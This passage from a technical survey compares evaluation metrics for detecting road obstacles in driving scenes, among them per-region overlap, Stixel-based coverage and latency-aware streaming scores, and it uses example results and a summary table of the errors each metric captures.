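Per-region overlap (PRO) comes from industrial inspection, where the anomalies are scratches, dents and other defects. George, Mihaylova and Anderson (2025), in *Explainable Deep Convolutional Multi-Type Anomaly Detection*, give the usual definition. For a mask obtained at score threshold δ,

PRO(δ) = average over all true components k of (marked pixels of k / all pixels of k)

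The evaluator lowers δ step by step and plots PRO against the pixel false positive rate. The final score, AUPRO, is the area under this curve up to a false positive rate of 0.3, divided by 0.3 so that a perfect detector scores 1.

PRO gives every obstacle the same weight, so missing the brick in the invented example lowers the score as much as missing the mattress. It has no overlap threshold τ, no size filter and no single δ. Because PRO measures only how much of each obstacle the mask covers, a loose patch around an obstacle can't turn a detection into a miss, as it can under component F1.

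False obstacles, however, count only by their area:

| | PRO | Pixel false positive rate | False obstacles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 | 0.5 | 0% | 0 |
| Detector 2 | 0.925 | 0.06% | 10 |
| Detector 3 | 1.0 | 0.20% | 1 |

The horizontal axis runs to 30%, so the difference between 0% and 0.20% barely changes the area under the curve. Detector 2 ranks last on component F1 but comfortably second here. If its 600 false pixels formed one spot instead of ten, its PRO and false positive rate would be the same.

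The limit of 0.3 is far too high for roads. On RoadObstacle21, a false positive rate of 30% means about 243,000 wrongly marked pixels per image, the area of more than a hundred average obstacles. Even a mask that covered all of every obstacle would be 99% clear road. As with AUROC, nearly all of the range consists of false positive rates too high for a car to use. A limit of about 0.001 would make the score more relevant to driving, but the scores could no longer be compared with published ones.

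Genilotti and colleagues brought PRO to simulated driving scenes in *AD4AD*, presumably with the usual limit. These are the results for four of their detectors with WideResNet, a large feature extractor:

| | PRO | AUPRC | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CFA | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.99 |
| RD4AD | 0.91 | 0.16 | 0.97 |
| PaDiM | 0.90 | 0.28 | 0.99 |
| STFPM | 0.89 | 0.34 | 0.99 |

CFA has the highest PRO and AUPRC. The other three have nearly equal PRO, but their AUPRC ranges from 0.16 to 0.34. RD4AD has the highest PRO of the three and the lowest AUPRC. All three cover most of the obstacles at false positive rates below the limit, but they differ in how much road they wrongly mark as obstacles in doing so.

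A detector can also have a high PRO and still miss small objects. Genilotti and colleagues inspected the score maps of their strongest detector, Dinomaly, and found that it tends to miss distant or tiny objects, although its PRO is 0.92. PRO gives small objects the same weight as large ones, but an object counts as covered if the detector marks it at any false positive rate in the lower part of the range, and that rate may be too high for a car to use.

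### Coverage against false detections per frame

The object-level metric of the original Lost and Found dataset has the average number of false detections per frame on its horizontal axis, which suits driving better. Pinggera and colleagues plotted the share of each obstacle's pixels that a method found against this number. Their detections were Stixels, narrow upright boxes of fixed width that stand on the road. A Stixel counted as false if more than half of it lay on labelled free road.

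At three false Stixels per frame, their best methods covered about 40% of an average obstacle. Halving the image resolution clearly lowered the scores on the curve, mainly because the methods did worse on the smallest and most distant obstacles, which now had the same weight as large ones.

Like PRO, this measure rewards coverage without requiring a good outline, and it penalizes false detections by their number. But that number depends on the fixed Stixel width, since a wide false patch counts as many Stixels and a narrow one as a single Stixel. The metric also accepts only Stixels, so a detector that produces pixel masks has to convert them first. Counting predicted components instead would remove that limit, but it would again require the size filter or something like it.

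### Late detections

All the scores so far compare the detector's output with the image it received, but by the time a slow detector finishes, the car has moved. Tian, Gao and colleagues (2024) address this in *Latency-aware Road Anomaly Segmentation in Videos* with 120,000 simulated frames at 60 frames per second, in which unusual objects appear 10 to 50 metres ahead of the car.

Their streaming AUROC and FPR95 compare the score map for the frame at time T with the labels for the frame at time T + Δt, where Δt is the detector's processing time, so even a mask that is perfect for the first frame no longer matches the labels if the scene changes during processing.

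The penalty is larger for closer obstacles. Suppose a car with a camera 1.5 metres above the road approaches a box 0.3 metres high at 50 km/h. During a half-second delay, the car travels about 7 metres. If the box was 50 metres away at the start, the old mask still covers about 30% of its new height in the image. If it was 20 metres away, the old mask misses it completely. With a delay of 50 milliseconds, the mask would still cover 83% of the height at 20 metres.

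The results of Genilotti and colleagues show why a results table should include timing. PaDiM has a PRO of 0.90 with WideResNet and 0.91 with MobileNet, a small feature extractor. But on their test computer, PaDiM takes 24 seconds per image with WideResNet and 45 milliseconds with MobileNet. A car at 50 km/h travels 333 metres in 24 seconds and 0.6 metres in 45 milliseconds.

Streaming scores depend on processing time, which varies with the computer, so results from different laboratories are comparable only if they used similar hardware. The scores may also be too harsh, because a car can use its measured speed to shift an old mask to where a stationary obstacle should now be. This correction is harder for a moving animal.

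Tian and colleagues also propose a temporal consistency metric that uses this kind of correction. It projects the prediction for one frame into a later frame and compares it with that frame's own prediction. This reveals false obstacles that flicker, but a detector that misses the same obstacle in every frame counts as perfectly consistent.

The streaming scores are still computed over pixels, so a late or missed brick counts according to its area. Component F1 or instance AP could also be computed against the later frame's labels to account for the delay. Even then, an average over frames would not directly show the distance at which the car first detected an obstacle, which determines whether it can stop.

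### Which errors each measure registers

In the table, a merge is one predicted object that covers several true ones, and a split is one true object predicted in several pieces.

| Measure | Missed obstacle | False obstacle | Merge | Split | Late detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUPRC | by area | by area | no | no | no |
| Component F1 | yes, unless it touches a detected one | yes, if larger than the size filter | only through the clear road in between | only if the size filter deletes pieces | no |
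| Instance AP | yes | yes, depending on confidence | yes | yes | no |
| Panoptic quality | yes | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Per-region overlap | yes | by area | no | no | no |
| Coverage against false Stixels | yes | yes, more for wide ones | no | no | no |
| Streaming AUROC and FPR95 | by area | by area | no | no | yes |
| Temporal consistency | no | only if it flickers | no | no | no |
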